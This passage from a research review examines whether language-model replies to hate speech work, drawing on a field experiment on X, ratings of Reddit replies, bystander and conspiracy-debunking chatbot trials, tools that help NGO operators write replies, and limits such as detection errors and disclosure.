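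The two field experiments also differed in which strategies worked. Empathy worked in 2021 and warnings did not, while in 2024 only fixed warnings showed any benefit. Bär and colleagues suggest that X has become more hostile, so users expect fewer consequences for what they post. That might explain why empathy stopped working, but it makes the warnings' success harder to explain. The effects are so small that chance could account for much of the difference.

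### Why raters liked tailored replies

In July 2026, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* reported more encouraging results from nearly 4,800 crowdworkers, who rated some of its models' replies to toxic Reddit comments. The best replies came from an ordinary Llama 2 model that was given, along with the comment, up to two earlier messages from the conversation and ten of the commenter's past comments. Raters who saw only the comment and the reply judged these replies more adequate, and more likely to bring the commenter back to civil discussion, than replies based on the comment alone.

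Most of the other versions did worse. An earlier paper on the project, *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima and Cresci, 2024), reported that tailored replies could be more persuasive "without compromising other characteristics". The 2026 abstract makes a more cautious claim and adds that several ways of tailoring made replies worse.

The two studies look contradictory mainly because they use the same words for different things.

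| | Experiment on X | Ratings of Reddit replies |
|---|---|---|
| "Generic" reply | Fixed message | Model's reply to the comment alone |
| "Contextualised" reply | Model's reply to the post alone | Model's reply using earlier messages or user history |
| Model | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters |
| Audience | People who had posted hate | Paid crowdworkers |
| Outcome | Deletions and later posts | Opinion of how persuasive a reply would be |

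The "contextualised" replies on X and the "generic" replies on Reddit were both based on the post alone. Both results could therefore be correct. Such a reply may do worse than a fixed warning, but may improve if the model is also given the conversation. Nobody has tested the Reddit project's best method on people who post hate.

The difference in outcome probably matters most. Crowdworkers guessed how a stranger would react, which is hard, and they agreed with each other very little. A weak model cannot explain the failure on X, since that experiment used the larger and newer of the two models. Both are old by late-2026 standards, though, and no published field experiment appears to have tested a current one.

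The Reddit study also raises doubts about fine-tuning. Raters preferred the ordinary model to all four fine-tuned versions they saw, although automatic scores had ranked some of these versions highly. Three of the four had been trained on Multi-Target CONAN. Given the same conversation and user history, the ordinary model included what the team calls a moderation act in every reply, while 91 per cent of replies from the version fine-tuned on Multi-Target CONAN and Reddit conversations had none. A reply counts as having one if it tells the user to do something, appeals to a norm or opens with a command.

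Many good expert replies would fail that test. For example, one CONAN operator wrote that every Muslim is also a potential peacemaker, which gives no instruction and cites no norm. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to dispute claims, as NGO operators do, while the raters preferred replies that sounded like a moderator's. The fine-tuned replies were also much shorter, and between 20 and 41 per cent of them were cut off, under ten tokens long or partly copied from the toxic comment.

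### Bystanders

Crowdworkers may better represent people who read an exchange without joining in. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this audience with Civilbot, a chatbot they built to answer hate speech. Their participants opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent online. Each chose eight topics, read a hateful post and a Civilbot reply on each, and answered questions before and after.

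Participants generally found the bot credible, but its shallow reasoning made it less persuasive. Replies that appealed to reason worked better than emotional ones, especially when the tone was friendly. A good reply encouraged some people to join in, while others felt that the bot had spoken for them. A bad reply put some people off and annoyed others into answering the post themselves. Using the bot could therefore reduce the number of replies that a platform's users write themselves. The study measured intentions, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

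### A chatbot that argues with believers

The most promising evidence that models can change minds comes from private conversations. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

A later trial tested whether this works when a theory is tied to prejudice. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, supported the work and published it as *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025). The researchers recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. Participants explained in their own words what they believed and why, then rated how confident they were. They were then split at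 random between three conditions:

- a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, tried to debunk the belief;
- a conversation with the same model about working from home;
- a short message calling the belief a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments.

*Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), an ADL press release, reports that debunking reduced belief by 16 per cent. Among people who started with an unfavourable view of Jews, favourability rose by 25 per cent. That may be a modest change, since a rise from 20 to 25 on a hundred-point scale is a 25 per cent increase. About half of the initial drop in belief remained more than a month later, according to Fox Business's *AI chatbots shown effective against antisemitic conspiracies in new study*.

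The debunking conversation did better than the message without counterarguments, which is close to denouncing. This is some evidence against the advice to avoid facts, at least when the conversation is long enough for a model to answer a person's own reasons.

But the volunteers differ from people who post hate in ways that make them easier to persuade. They had agreed to take part and to read what the model wrote, and no followers were watching to see them back down. Users in the X experiment got one unsolicited public reply from a stranger. Many people who believe a conspiracy theory never post about it, and many hateful posts are just insults, with no claim to debunk.

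The outcomes also differ. Volunteers reported their own beliefs, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To learn whether the conversations reduce hate speech, researchers would have to invite people who post it and then monitor their accounts. Those who accepted would probably be the most open to persuasion.

### Help for people who write replies

A model can also help people write replies and let them decide whether to post. In their 2021 work with CONAN's partner NGOs, Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues built a website that tracked anti-Muslim tweets and suggested replies. The suggestions came from stored CONAN pairs because the team worried that operators would waste time correcting a model's bad sentences.

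In all, 112 operators from Britain, France and Italy tried the website, 62 with suggested replies and 50 without. Operators could edit one of four suggestions or write a new reply. They saved 999 edited suggestions and 335 new replies.

| Average minutes per reply | UK | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool, estimated separately | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Edited suggestion | 4.95 | 2.13 | 4.30 |
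| New reply written after seeing suggestions | 4.21 | 3.62 | 4.98 |

Chung and colleagues report that the tool cut the time by half but, as with CONAN, the eight minutes probably include pauses, while the website timed individual replies. The 50 operators without suggestions did not have to write replies in the test, so they cannot serve as a comparison. Within the same sessions, editing a suggestion was 41 per cent faster than writing a new reply in France and 14 per cent faster in Italy, but 18 per cent slower in Britain. The British group had more training and included some professionals, who may have found the suggestions less useful.

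Operators rated the suggestions 6.9 out of 10 on average. Some thought the suggestions could transform the work, especially for beginners, but advised using them as templates instead of posting them word for word.

Schmidt and Koch found that their browser tool, which offers model-written suggestions, slowed people down. Average writing time rose from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes, and nine of the ten participants took longer, even though they had already answered the same hateful texts without help. Entering their own ideas and comparing three suggestions took time, and participants had less time to save because they already wrote quickly without the tool.

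Replies written with the tool took longer, but other participants rated them higher, including 3.60 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 3.29 for replies written without it. However, agreement between raters was low, and everyone wrote without the tool first, so practice may explain the higher ratings. Four people became more willing to post their replies, two became less willing and four did not change, but nobody posted anything.

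Neither study measured whether the replies changed anyone's behaviour. A tool that halves writing time lets an NGO post twice as many replies, but this reduces hate speech only if the replies have some effect. A slower tool could still be worthwhile if it helped people reply who would otherwise stay silent. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that only a quarter of Germans who had seen hate speech online had intervened. Some of Schmidt and Koch's participants doubted that they would write counterspeech outside the study, even with the tool.

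People may also care about who wrote a reply. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) cites research in which people hesitated to post fully machine-written replies because the replies did not sound like them. Schmidt and Koch's participants felt responsible for the finished text when it started from their own idea.

### What five NGOs asked for

Dinkar and colleagues consulted five NGOs that work on violence against women. The NGOs wanted help with decisions that come before writing a reply, including whether to reply at all. Some charities have strict policies against engaging with the person who posted the abuse.

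One group suggested writing replies that shut down the abuser, support the victim and inform bystanders all at once. The review team knows of no counterspeech dataset that records which of these people a reply addresses, and about 43 per cent of the studies they reviewed do not mention the group under attack.

The right response also depends on the kind of abuse. Two of the NGOs described men who know a woman personally and spread lies or private images to isolate her from her community. An argument about equality will not help her much. But when a crowd attacks one person, the number of supportive replies may matter more than the quality of each. This is perhaps the best case for automatic replies, though none of the trials above tested it.

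### What still limits scale

Hate speech has to be found before anyone can answer it. Chung and colleagues' website searched for about 20 hashtags and keywords per language, and operators pointed out that it missed anti-Muslim tweets that contained none of these terms. Obermaier and colleagues report that implicit hate speech is more common than explicit hate speech, and it is hard for both people and software to recognise. Two of the five NGOs noted that abusers also change their spelling and vocabulary to avoid detection.

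Even a good detector makes many mistakes when hate speech is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of these and 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 hateful posts and 198 harmless ones. A bot that replied to every flagged post would wrongly accuse someone about seven times in ten.

Human review prevents most of these mistakes but limits the number of replies. Bär and colleagues checked every post before replying and made sure each reply had a suitable tone. They answered only about 60 users per weekday, although a model can write thousands of replies in that time. They say software could select the posts, but they kept the manual check to protect users.

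A toxicity filter cannot replace the reviewer. In the Reddit study, it would have removed the 3 to 13 per cent of replies from fine-tuned models that were toxic, but let through most of the broken ones, along with polite replies that contained false claims. Checking facts takes the most time, and operators saved little or no time in data collection when drafts contained claims to verify.

Repetition is also easier to notice when there are many replies. Bär and colleagues wrote five versions of each fixed message so that users would not notice a pattern. Five may be enough for a few hundred replies but not for a permanent service. Tailoring does not fully prevent repetition, as two of Llama's three published warnings mention damage to "your personal and professional reputation". In the Reddit study, the ordinary model's replies were the best liked, but they were more alike than the fine-tuned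 model's, and 90 per cent contained a stock phrase of moderation. A rater who sees a few replies may not mind the repetition, but a regular forum user would soon notice it.

Disclosure is the hardest limit to assess. The young activists in one of Dinkar and colleagues' focus groups all agreed that a machine-written reply should be labelled as such. They also rejected a female persona for a bot, because they expected abusers to dismiss it. In the X experiment, users learned only after the study ended that they had been part of it. An NGO or platform running a permanent service would find it hard to keep its use of a model secret for long.

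Nobody knows how much less effective replies would be if they were labelled as machine-written. Bär and colleagues suspect that users resisted the tailored replies because they recognised them as machine-written, but they did not test this. Evidence from other settings is more reassuring. The Reddit raters found the ordinary model's replies more artificial than the fine-tuned model's, but also more persuasive. The antisemitism researchers cite work in which debunking conversations were effective even when people believed they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to matter more than the source. A field experiment that sent the same replies with and without a label could settle the question.
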